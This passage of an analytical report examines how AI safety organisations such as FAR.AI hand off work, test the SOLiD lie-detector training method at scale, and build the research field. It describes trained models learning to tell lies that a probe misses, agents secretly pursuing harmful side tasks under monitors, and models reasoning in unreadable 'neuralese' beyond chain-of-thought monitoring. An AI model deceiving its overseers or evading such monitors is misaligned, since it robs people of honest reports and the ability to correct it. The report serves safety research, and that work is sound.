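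Organisations can choose arrangements between separation and full integration. Williamson describes long-term contracts in which the parties make commitments to each other, and notes that a supplier can redesign a product to be less specialised, though it then performs somewhat worse. A safety nonprofit could likewise write its software for general use, or lend an engineer to the team taking over. Organisations can also share board members. Gleave sits on METR's board, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*.

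Williamson proposes a useful test for any reorganisation, which is to presume that the existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a better one that is feasible and worth switching to. Failed handoffs between organisations are therefore not enough to justify integration. Its supporters also have to show that a single organisation would get more good work into use, even after allowing for what it would do worse.

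### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate what the decision depends on. Suppose an idea must pass through five stages, with a hand-off between consecutive stages. Specialists succeed at their own stages 80% of the time, but only half of their hand-offs work. In an integrated organisation, 80% of hand-offs work, but each stage succeeds only 60% of the time because the organisation's attention is more divided.

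An idea reaches use only if every stage and every hand-off succeeds. If there are five stages and four hand-offs, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that the idea reaches use is *s*⁵ × *h*⁴, where *s* is the chance of success at each stage and *h* is the chance at each hand-off.

| Arrangement | Each stage (*s*) | Each hand-off (*h*) | All five stages | All four hand-offs | Ideas reaching use |
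|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.80 | 0.50 | 32.8% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Integrated organisation | 0.60 | 0.80 | 7.8% | 41.0% | 3.2% |
| Integrated organisation at break-even | 0.549 | 0.80 | 5.0% | 41.0% | 2.0% |

Integration gets about 50% more ideas into use, even though it makes every stage worse. But small changes could reverse this advantage. Specialists do better if the integrated organisation's quality at each stage falls below about 0.55, or if they raise the success rate of their own hand-offs from 50% to 56%, which might take only clearer documentation and a few introductions.

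Partial integration can be worse than none. With the same numbers, joining just two neighbouring stages lowers the share of ideas reaching use from 2.0% to 1.8%, because two stages get worse and only one hand-off improves. Joining three raises the share to 2.2%. In practice, an organisation with two stages would probably stay more focused than one with five, but it would need a success rate of at least 63% at each of its stages to match full separation.

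The calculation treats the stages as independent, which is unrealistic because a strong idea tends to do well at every stage. Suppose that the chance of success at each stage is 0.2 above the average for half of all ideas and 0.2 below it for the other half. Specialists then get 3.4% of ideas into use and the integrated organisation 6.9%, so integration looks better than before. But if specialists are also more likely to pick up strong ideas than weak ones, their hand-offs work more often for the ideas that matter most, and integration loses some of this advantage.

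The integrated organisation's advantage also depends on costs. If every stage costs the same, specialists carry out about 81 stages of work for each idea that reaches use, including work on ideas that fail, while the integrated organisation carries out about 59. It loses this advantage if its stages cost 37% more than the specialists'. Stages are unlikely to all cost the same, however, because testing a method on very large models is expensive. If the third stage, applied research, accounted for nearly all the cost, the two arrangements would cost almost the same per success, with specialists running 7.8 large tests and the integrated organisation 7.2.

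A more serious problem is that the example counts every idea that reaches use as a success, when some ideas should fail. If a lie detector has a hidden flaw and each of four outside recipients independently has an even chance of noticing it, the flaw gets past all four only about 6% of the time. Teams in an integrated organisation may share the assumption that hid the flaw, so if the first team misses it, the others may too. If they always miss it when the first team does, the flaw gets through half the time. An integrated organisation can reduce this risk by paying outsiders to attack its methods and letting them publish what they find.

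### Evidence from successful charities

The best-known evidence for combining different kinds of nonprofit work comes from outside AI. In *Forces for Good* (2007), Leslie Crutchfield and Heather McLeod Grant studied twelve US nonprofits that they judged to have had exceptional impact. They identified six shared practices, including combining direct services with advocacy, and concluded that the more these organisations did of both, the more they achieved.

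Self-Help, a lender in North Carolina, is the clearest example in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Creating High-Impact Nonprofits* of combining direct services with advocacy. It gave home loans to people who could not get ordinary mortgages, but predatory lenders were undermining its work by charging vulnerable borrowers excessive fees and interest. Self-Help organised a coalition that won the first state law against such lending, then set up a centre that helped local groups pass similar laws in 22 more states. Self-Help had lent more than $4.5 billion, but according to the article, its advocacy created far more value than its loans. Its experience as a lender helped it see which law was needed, and FAR.AI hopes that testing models will inform its advice to governments in the same way.

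Crutchfield and Grant asked nearly 2,800 nonprofit leaders to nominate organisations with the most significant impact, and more than 500 replied. The researchers discussed the nominations with over 60 experts, narrowed the list to about 35 and chose a varied group of twelve. They then spent two years studying the twelve through interviews, visits and internal documents. They counted a practice as shared if at least ten of the twelve followed it.

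This method can't show that the practices caused the success, because it includes no comparable group of unsuccessful nonprofits. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, illustrates the problem by joking that all successful executives brush their teeth. Business authors have used samples of successful companies to recommend focusing on a single core business, which is almost the opposite of Crutchfield and Grant's advice. Denrell replies that Kodak and Xerox were focused too, and that such companies often do very badly over time.

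Risky strategies are especially likely to look better than they are. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell shows that a risky practice can seem to improve performance among surviving organisations even if it makes no difference overall, because it produces more extreme results in both directions and the failures are no longer there to observe. Integration may well be such a practice, since an organisation that takes on four kinds of work could achieve something no specialist can, or do all four badly and close.

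The selection of the twelve also favoured advocacy, because Crutchfield and Grant looked for organisations that had changed a larger system, such as government policy, and groups that lobby are more likely to have done that. Success may also have come before the advocacy. Habitat for Humanity, for instance, added advocacy only after a decade or more of building houses, when it already had a reputation to draw on.

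In *World Changers?*, a review of the book for Philanthropy Roundtable, Leslie Lenkowsky objected that it relied on information from the organisations themselves and measured their activity instead of their results. The book reports how many houses Habitat built, for example, but not how much they reduced the housing problem. He also noted that ten of the twelve organisations had kept the same leader while they built their reputations, so steady leadership could explain their success just as well as any of the six practices.

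Even taken at face value, the study gives integration only limited support. One of its six practices, combining services with advocacy, is a much smaller step than running five stages of research, field-building and policy work. Another is to share money, expertise and talent with other nonprofits, which would suit a specialist with good partners. Crutchfield and Grant also put more weight on how these organisations worked with outsiders than on how they ran themselves.

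The Goldhirsch Foundation in Boston nevertheless vowed to use the six practices when choosing which charities to consider, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *To Identify Stellar Groups, Authors Tell Foundations to Look Beyond Results*. If many funders did this, adopting the practices would help charities raise money whether or not the practices worked. A better study would follow every nonprofit founded in a given period, including those that closed, and compare the integrated ones with the specialists.

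### Whether implementation is short of money

A more direct argument for adding later stages is that AI safety spends too little on putting its ideas into practice. Michael Dickens reviewed the field for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The review's executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, puts funding for implementation at less than 10% of funding for all research. It attributes the figure to "quick estimates" and doesn't show the calculation.

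For the review, Dickens asked ChatGPT to compare technical research with policy work, and it answered that research has about twice as many people and twice as much money. He also cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Combining the two headcount ratios gives a figure close to the one in the summary. For every eight people in technical research, there would be three policy researchers and one advocate, so advocates would equal about 9% of all researchers.

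This is weak evidence for a claim about money. Green-Lowe's ratio counts people, and advocates may cost more or less than researchers. Dickens says that ChatGPT miscounted some things, included policy work unrelated to extreme risks and left out many independent researchers. He believes the true imbalance is larger, but says he made no serious attempt to measure it.

"Implementation" also has a narrow meaning here. It covers drafting laws, briefing officials and communicating with the public, but not the engineering and persuasion needed to get a method into a developer's products. The figure therefore gives some support to adding a policy team, but is almost no help in judging whether adoption work is short of money.

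It may also be out of date. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, wrote in 2026 that governments and philanthropists were moving quickly. It noted that the EU's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over frontier AI in August, and that President Trump had signed an order in June for the government to test models' hacking abilities before release. More money may now be going into policy work, but there is also more policy work to do.

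The shortage is still plausible. A commenter on Dickens's review, who serves on an OECD working group on AI, wrote that big companies employ people whose main job is to attend the committees that write technical standards, while safety groups have a few people who fit this in around other work. The commenter also thought such work was harder for funders to assess than a prominent publication. An integrated organisation could pay for it out of a general budget, but a funder could equally pay a specialist to do it full-time.

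### Questions to answer before adding a stage

A founder who is thinking of taking on another stage should be able to answer these questions with names and figures.

1. Which pieces of work have stopped at this hand-off, and why? A founder who can't name any may be solving a problem that the organisation doesn't have.
2. Has anyone asked the likely recipients what they would need? They may want better documentation, a few months of an engineer's time or a grant, all of which cost less than a new department.
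3. How much of the next stage depends on knowledge that only the present team has? The more generic the work, the stronger the case for paying someone else to do it.
4. How well would the organisation do this stage compared with the best available specialist, and how much worse would its existing work become? The estimate should include the time of senior staff, who will have to hire and manage people in an unfamiliar trade.
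5. Who outside the organisation could find a serious mistake before the method reaches users, and would the founder stop the project if they did?
6. What would the same money achieve if it went to an existing specialist or helped to start a new one?
7. If a capable specialist appeared in two years' time, would the organisation hand the stage over?

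## Taking a safety method from first result to a test at scale

Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD) is FAR.AI's method for training models with the help of a lie detector. FAR.AI published the first result in 2025 and a test on models up to 50 times larger in 2026. In the second study, SOLiD still worked on large models but became expensive when the lie detector had been trained on the wrong data.

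### How SOLiD works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reviewer who chooses between two answers but can't check the facts may prefer a reassuring lie, and the training then rewards lying. Having experts check every answer would cost too much, so SOLiD uses a lie detector to choose which answers they see.

In one example from FAR.AI's dataset, an AI assistant for an entertainment app has access to a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. One possible answer admits the mistake, and the other denies it and mentions that use of the app is up 12%. SOLiD handles such a pair in four steps:

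1. Researchers train the detector on a small set of answers that they already know to be truthful or deceptive. The detector, a linear probe, takes the model's internal activity at a layer halfway through the network and converts it into a probability that the answer is a lie.
2. The detector scores each new answer and flags those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.
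3. Flagged answers go to a costly, trusted reviewer who can recognise a lie. The rest go to a cheap reviewer who may be fooled.
4. The reviewers' preferences train a reward model, which predicts how they would rate any answer. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model rates highly.

The trusted reviewer will probably reject the denial if the detector flags it, but if not, the cheap reviewer will probably prefer the denial to the truth. SOLiD therefore still rewards some lying, and whether it produces an honest model depends on the details of training.

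### The first result

To find out which details matter, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations, for *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Each conversation has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained the lie detector on 5% of the conversations and used most of the rest to train models with up to 8 billion parameters from Llama, Meta's open-weight family.

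A fixed rule stood in for the human reviewers. It gave an undetected lie a score of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance of preferring a lie with score *R* to the truth was *e*^*R* / (*e*^*R* + *e*), which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average lie scores 2 − 3*t*. The truth scores 1, so even a detector that catches just over a third of lies should discourage lying. But some models trained with a detector that caught 60–70% of lies ended up lying in more than 85% of their answers, because they had learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

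Three conditions favoured honesty. The first was a better detector. When it caught more than 80% of lies, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time. The second was a training method that gave the model less room to try different answers. The models that lied most were trained with GRPO, in which a model writes several answers and learns from their scores. Models trained with DPO, in which a model learns from pairs of existing answers, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The third was a strong penalty for moving away from the behaviour of an earlier, more honest version of the model. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening this penalty cut the rate of lying under GRPO from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%.

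These "honest" results are less impressive given that the 8-billion-parameter model already gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions before this training, often where the background facts included someone forcing the assistant to lie. A final rate just under 25% means SOLiD stopped the reviewers' bad judgement from making the model much worse. The best runs did improve on the original model, with rates of around 7% or 8%.

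*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study, recommends using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a method like DPO and a substantial penalty. However, DPO usually produces a less capable model than GRPO.

### The test on larger models

The first study found no clear trend with size among its three small models, and scaling up could plausibly help or hurt. Larger models represent truth and falsehood more distinctly, which helps the detector, but larger reward models also learn the cheap reviewer's mistakes more accurately, which strengthens the incentive to lie.

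*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models with up to 32 billion. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The Qwen results were noisier, but undetected deception also tended to fall with model size at high detection rates.

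The detector catches 99% of the dataset's ready-made lies, but 14% of the answers that the model wrote after training were undetected lies. Both figures can be true because they cover different answers, and because the researchers used a much less sensitive setting for the final measurement, counting a lie as detected only if the detector was at least 99.9% sure.

SOLiD caused only part of the fall. Before training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, partly because small models invent things. In a statistical analysis, a model's honesty before the final round of training mattered about as much as the reward model's incentive to lie. SOLiD still helped, since with detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, the larger models told fewer undetected lies after that round than before it.

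The team also tested SOLiD-Defer, a version that rejects every flagged answer without asking a trusted reviewer, so experts only need to label the examples that train the detector. It did about as well as the standard version when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, with undetected deception of roughly 10–20%.

### What false alarms cost

The case for SOLiD rests on saving expert time, and how much it saves depends on how common lies are. Cundy and Gleave calculate the number of expert labels as

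*n*/*f* + *N* × [*t* × *f* + *p* × (1 − *f*)],

where *n* is the number of lies needed to train the detector, *f* is the share of answers that are lies, *N* is the number of answers to label, *t* is the share of lies the detector catches and *p* is the share of honest answers it wrongly flags. In their main experiment half of the 120,000 answers were lies, so SOLiD needed about 54,600 expert labels. Spending the same number on random checks would also have made lying unprofitable.

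SOLiD has a clear advantage when lies are rarer. If one answer in ten is a lie and a rougher detector is trained on only 300 lies, SOLiD needs about 18,000 expert labels. Checking that many answers at random would still reward lying more than honesty. But when most answers are honest, wrongly flagging even a small share of them leads to many unnecessary reviews.

The second study found SOLiD's main weakness here. A detector trained on DolusChat makes few mistakes on DolusChat, but a developer may have no labelled lies from its own training data and have to use a detector trained on other data. As substitutes, the researchers tried MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie, and a list of 612 simple statements, half of them false. The table uses the error rates Hollinsworth and colleagues report for detectors that catch 90% of lies. The last two columns are calculated from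 those rates and include the reviews that correctly find a lie.

| Model family | Detector's training data | Honest answers wrongly flagged, per 100,000 | Reviews per lie caught if 10% of answers are lies | Reviews per lie caught if 1% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Matched | 300 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | Matched | 1,900 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Llama | Other | 3,700–14,000 | 1.4–2.4 | 5–16 |
| Qwen | Other | 43,000–67,000 | 5.3–7.7 | 48–75 |

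At an invented but plausible price of $10 per expert review, false alarms add $3,000 per 100,000 honest answers in the best case and $670,000 in the worst. Checking every answer would take 10 reviews per lie if 10% of answers were lies, and 100 if 1% were. A badly matched detector on Qwen therefore saves about a quarter to a half of the cost of checking everything, but still misses one lie in ten. On Llama even a borrowed detector saves most of the money, but a developer can't assume that its own model will behave like Llama.

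A mismatch can also arise within one dataset. The team trained a detector on answers written by other companies' models, then applied it to answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At high detection rates, the detector wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training it on the Llama model's own answers largely solved this.

SOLiD-Defer avoids the cost of review, and it kept undetected deception low even when a borrowed detector wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers. But it penalises the model for those wrongly flagged answers, and the study didn't measure whether this makes the model less useful.

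### Why few organisations run such tests

Testing a known method on bigger models suits neither universities nor companies very well. An academic gets more credit for a new idea than for repeating an experiment at 50 times the size, and may not have the engineers for the larger experiment. FAR.AI's team wrote its own training software and compressed the 405-billion-parameter model to fit on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A company has the engineers and chips but mostly needs them for its own products, and it may not want to disturb a training process that already works. Funding came instead from government and philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences supported the first study, and Coefficient Giving paid for most of the second.

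The computing for the first study was fairly cheap. The published experiments took about 2,800 hours on H100 chips, and developing the techniques took another 15,000. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, the total comes to about $44,500, probably much less than the researchers' salaries. More than 80% of that went on development, so a budget based only on the published experiments would have been far too small.

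Both studies adjusted existing models. Methods that change a model's training from the start cost far more to test. One such method is data filtering, which removes dangerous material, such as papers on anthrax, from the training text. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave said that each training run costs about $100,000 for a near-replica of Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano model and about $2 million for a 120-billion-parameter model. He considers both affordable for a nonprofit, with the larger run reserved for final validation.

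Ten small runs and one large one would cost about $3 million, up to a tenth of the more than $30 million in funding that FAR.AI announced in January 2026. An organisation of that size could afford one or two such projects at a time, so it has to choose carefully which methods to test at scale. Tight budgets also weaken the evidence. The SOLiD team ran few experiments on its largest model and repeated only some of the others to check that the results weren't due to chance.

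### What a developer would still need

FAR.AI has not reported that any developer uses SOLiD. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the biggest obstacle is probably a lack of varied detector training data similar to what developers use.

The detector's performance depends on the kind of lie as well as the subject. The team collected most of the Llama models' lies by instructing the models to deceive, and the detector caught nearly all of these. The models told the rest without being instructed to, and at its normal setting the detector flagged only 9% of those from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers point out that these lies were subtle, relying on omission or euphemism, and that some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. This partly excuses the low detection rates, but developers most need to catch uninstructed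 lies, and a cheap reviewer is likely to miss subtle ones too.

The detector may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found this problem in another type of probe, which responded to deceptive instructions whether or not the model went on to deceive. Probes trained on plain examples also failed after trivial changes in style. Adding four writing styles to the training data made the probes work on styles they had not seen, which suggests that better data can solve part of the problem.

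FAR.AI has since tried to supply that data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) released 163,016 labelled transcripts for training lie detectors. In a test in which AI agents secretly pursued a harmful side task, their best probe scored a harmful step higher than an innocent one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. But only 5.5% of the transcripts include a model's reasoning, and most of the situations are artificial. The test also measured only how well the probe detects harmful steps, so it doesn't show that the same data would make SOLiD work in training.

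Several other gaps remain:

- **Hidden information.** Every lie in DolusChat contradicts facts in the conversation, so a monitor that simply reads the text would do better than a probe. SOLiD needs a test in which the text alone doesn't reveal the lie.
- **Current training methods.** Developers increasingly train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on long written reasoning. The SOLiD studies cover neither.
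- **Real reviewers.** A simple rule chose between one truthful and one deceptive answer each time. Real reviewers often compare two honest answers of different quality, and they disagree with each other.
- **Side effects.** A developer would want to know whether SOLiD makes a model worse at anything else.

Developers do use or study probes for other purposes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that they worked well alongside other classifiers, though unfamiliar data remained a difficult problem. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's safeguards against misuse combine a probe that has a low threshold for flagging with a reasoning model that checks what it flags. SOLiD divides the work in a similar way, but false alarms cost much less when an AI reviews them. An AI reviewer could make SOLiD affordable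 if it could recognise the lies that people miss.

### When to drop a method

A team that has spent a year on a method will usually find a reason to continue. An integrated organisation is especially exposed to this, because it can pass the method to its own next team without having to convince an outsider. It should therefore decide before the large experiments which results would make it stop. These are the main warning signs:

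- **The benefit shrinks as models grow.** SOLiD passes this test, although some of its improvement comes from larger models being more honest to begin with.
- **Something simpler works as well.** Random checks would have been enough in the first study's main set-up, and text-reading monitors would beat the probe on DolusChat. SOLiD has yet to prove itself on rare lies that the text doesn't reveal.
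- **It works only on data made for it.** This is SOLiD's most expensive problem, and the results on Qwen would justify stopping if better data didn't improve them.
- **It measures the wrong thing.** A detector that catches instructed lies and misses most others may be in this position.
- **Failure is worse than doing nothing, and nobody can predict it.** SOLiD can turn a model that lies 22% of the time into one that lies more than 85% of the time. The first study identified conditions that prevent this, which is a good reason to have continued.
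- **Success depends on conditions that developers won't accept.** A method that works only with an outdated form of training will not be used, however good its results.

FAR.AI could settle much of this for SOLiD in its next experiment by training a detector on its new transcripts and then testing it on lies that a model tells without being instructed to, using a model and a subject that the transcripts don't cover. If the detector caught fewer than half of those lies while wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers, FAR.AI would do better to keep its probes for monitoring agents and stop developing SOLiD as a training method.

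## Building a research field with workshops, grants and fellowships

FAR.AI can't establish on its own that SOLiD works. The same small group built the dataset, the lie detector and the training method, so its members may all overlook the same problems. They also can't see the training data of the companies that might use the method. A method like this usually needs a research field, with other researchers to repeat the experiments and challenge the results, newcomers to learn the subject, and someone inside each AI company who knows the method well enough to argue for it.

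Research on the "jailbreak tax", the ability a model loses when someone jailbreaks it, shows the value of replication. A group at ETH Zurich trained a model to refuse maths questions and found that jailbreaking it cut its accuracy by up to 92%. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers at Anthropic later found that the tax nearly vanishes in newer frontier models. A FAR.AI team found the same for open-weight models, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). A developer that had relied on the first result would have thought its models safer than they were, because it would have expected attackers to gain little from jailbreaking them.

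### What each kind of programme is for

FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops are large general meetings where people learn what others are working on and look for collaborators. The first, in San Francisco in February 2023, had 80 participants, according to *Past Events*. Recent ones have been two to four times as large.

| Workshop | Date | Attendance | Machine-learning conference nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
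| Singapore | April 2025 | More than 150 | ICLR |
| San Diego | December 2025 | More than 300 | NeurIPS |
| London | March 2026 | More than 200 | None |
| Seoul | July 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML |

Holding a workshop next to a big conference saves travel and attracts researchers who don't think of themselves as safety specialists. The location also affects who speaks. The Seoul programme included researchers from Alibaba and from Fudan and Tsinghua universities, while the London one included officials from the EU's AI Office. These workshops are broad surveys more than working meetings. According to FAR.AI's newsletter *Building Bridges* (2025), the Singapore workshop had more than 40 presentations, which leaves little time to settle disagreements.

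Smaller meetings suit work on a single technical problem. In April 2024 FAR.AI brought together scientists who had separately arrived at similar ideas for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, and they wrote a joint position paper. In February 2026 FAR.AI held a workshop on deception for about 25 researchers. Its events for other audiences include policy conferences in Washington.

FAR.AI has $12 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to grant to academics and independent researchers. The *Grantmaking* page lists four recipients, including Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, who is studying how highly capable systems fail. FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because it has little capacity to evaluate applications. This favours people already known in the field, so it does little to bring in new ones. FAR.AI says it plans to open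 some calls to everyone.

In mid-2026 Gleave announced a further $2 million programme for the safety of open-weight models, and invited academics and independent researchers to contact him. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, argued for such work at the Seoul workshop. She said that most safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and that almost nobody has seriously tried to make open models safe without that control. Her own method is data filtering, which took over ten times as much effort to undo as any other method. She thinks it suits little beyond chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. Gleave puts the cost of a small training run at $100,000, so $2 million would cover 20 runs with nothing left for salaries, and the programme can support a handful of teams.

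Fellowships train people through months of supervised research. FAR.AI plans to take at least 20 fellows a year, some of whom could later join its staff or take its methods to other employers. Shared offices such as FAR.Labs give people regular informal contact. FAR.Labs also hosts a weekly seminar that people elsewhere can watch online. Recent speakers include Aaron Scher of MIRI, an organisation whose strategy is very different from FAR.AI's.

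### The design of the London workshop

FAR.AI chose the London participants carefully. The application form asked applicants about their experience, their goals and whom they wanted to meet, according to *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer's account. The newcomer, who held a fellowship in Cambridge, estimates that FAR.AI invited only about 15% of the fellows who applied.

Gleave sat on the programme committee with three outsiders: Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois. FAR.AI's recap, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), covers 34 speakers. By main affiliation, 11 came from universities and research institutes, eight from Google DeepMind, seven from nonprofits, six from British or EU government bodies and two from smaller companies. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Staff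 of those companies may have attended, but people could learn much more from the programme about what Google DeepMind wanted than about what its rivals wanted.

Several speakers told researchers what potential users of their work need. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind asked theorists for testable predictions and for proposals that account for computing costs and implementation difficulty. Simon Möller of the EU's AI Office explained where researchers could strengthen the code of practice for advanced models. These talks address failed hand-offs directly, because researchers who know what recipients need can design their work accordingly.

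Everything at the venue and on the event's app was off the record by default. Participants could let journalists report a conversation, and plenary speakers could choose to speak on the record. According to the *London Alignment Workshop* page, the press also may not record or photograph most sessions without consent. These rules make it easier for company staff to admit problems, but they prevent outsiders from checking what the meeting achieved.

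The app listed everyone present and let them book one-to-one meetings. The newcomer had three or four of these a day, and many more conversations over coffee and meals. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who then gave detailed criticism of the newcomer's project on removing dangerous knowledge from models. Another researcher suggested a collaboration. This is one enthusiastic person's experience, but it suggests the meetings and informal conversations mattered more than the talks.

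### Getting a written result

The London workshop produced recordings and a recap but no joint conclusions, whereas FAR.AI designed the deception workshop to reach joint conclusions. After five talks, participants split into groups. One group proposed about 30 ways to test lie detectors and ranked them. Its top choice was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team tries to catch it.

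FAR.AI had also drafted 13 principles for judging methods of detecting deception. Participants debated them, added two and voted on whether each was essential, desirable or neither. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) includes these votes:

| What a study should report | Essential | Desirable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily the method adapts to new kinds of model | 16 | 0 | 1 |
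| How well it transfers to different data | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| The intended balance of missed lies and false alarms | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Known failures, from deliberate attacks if possible | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| The computing and data it requires | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| What happens when a model trains against the detector | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The last vote is awkward for FAR.AI, because SOLiD trains models against a detector. Participants thought it important to show that a detector is safe to use in training, but too large a task for every new study. A study could therefore meet all the essential principles without showing this. The outside participants who ranked tests also gave low marks to simple transcripts of models lying on instruction, because they were too easy or too unlike real deception. Much of the data behind SOLiD has this weakness.

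Between 14 and 17 people took part in each vote, so the principles are advice from a small, invited group. They could still help reviewers and funders compare studies.

### A proposal that developers resisted

Agreement is harder to reach when it would bind companies. FAR.AI held another workshop on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. This text often reveals that a model has recognised that it is being tested or that it intends to deceive someone. Developers could lose this warning by building models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read.

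One proposal at the workshop was that any developer training such a model should tell the others, though it would remain free to go ahead. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that many developers were very reluctant because they thought a notice would give away intellectual property. He replied that they would reveal only what they were doing, not how, which amounts to "one bit of information". He now suspects that a third party will have to step in.

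The developers' objection has some force. A company that learns a well-funded rival has chosen neuralese has reason to think the approach may be worth copying, so notices could speed up the change they were meant to discourage.

It is also hard to say which models would require a notice. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (September 2026) described a report that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computational depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that it still wrote down much of its reasoning. Some safety researchers were alarmed anyway. Unless a promise about neuralese set a numerical limit on depth, OpenAI could have kept it and still released Astra without notice.

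The problem is likely to grow. In November, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. They found that better basic training and some architecture changes let a model do more without writing down its reasoning.

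Developers have accepted weaker norms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish tests of how well people can follow a model's reasoning and avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. That condition lets each company decide when performance matters more. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

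Researchers at a workshop can change how they do their own work, but they usually can't make commitments for their employers. A host that wants companies to commit to giving notice when they cross a threshold should invite people with the authority to agree, and send them a draft beforehand that defines the threshold. An independent body could receive the notices in confidence and alert the other companies only when several had crossed the threshold, which would reveal less about any one of them.

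### Whether these programmes change anything

Funding for this work has grown. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.8 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and other field-building, according to its *FAR AI — AI Field Building*. A year later it recommended another $6.65 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*.

Attendance figures are weak evidence of what the money achieved. The four recent Alignment Workshops had about 850 attendances in total, but some people went to more than one, and many already worked on AI safety. The figures also don't show whether attendees would have met anyway or did anything differently afterwards. FAR.AI's *Events* page describes its impact in general terms and prints three testimonials, including one from Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who had spoken at a FAR.AI workshop in 2024.

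FAR.AI could easily claim too much credit for work that follows its events. Micah Carroll of OpenAI spoke about chain of thought at the deception workshop in February 2026, and in November he was one of the senior researchers on OpenAI's study of the subject. But he was an expert before FAR.AI invited him, and OpenAI had its own reasons to do the study. The case for FAR.AI's influence is stronger in AI control. FAR.AI and Redwood Research have run conferences on it, the latest with 200 participants, and FAR.AI's *News* page reports that frontier developers are now putting control into practice. The conferences may have helped, but so did Redwood's research and the companies' own need to supervise AI agents.

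Tracking what participants do afterwards is more informative than counting them. GovAI reported that about 60% of its fellows were in longer-term governance jobs after a year, but it had no comparison group, so the fellowships might account for most of those careers or very few.

Published research is also hard to credit to a fellowship. Fellows at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, wrote *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*. They found that a model's reasoning can look faithful but still be hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors, and they released their test for others to use. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to run tests of this kind. The paper shows that fellows can do useful work, though some of them might have done it at a university or company instead.

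A fellowship could measure its effect by choosing twice as many good finalists as it has places and filling the places by lottery. Suppose that a year later 60% of the fellows and 40% of the other finalists work in the field. The study would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. A programme with 20 fellows a year would need almost five years to reach that number, so small programmes would do better to pool their results.

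Workshops could run a similar test more quickly. FAR.AI already asks applicants what they hope to achieve and turns many of them away. It could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, then ask all of them a year later, invited or not, whether they had reached their goals, found a collaborator or changed their research. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how much an invitation helps a borderline applicant, which is what organisers need to know when deciding whether to invite one.

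### When the host has its own agenda

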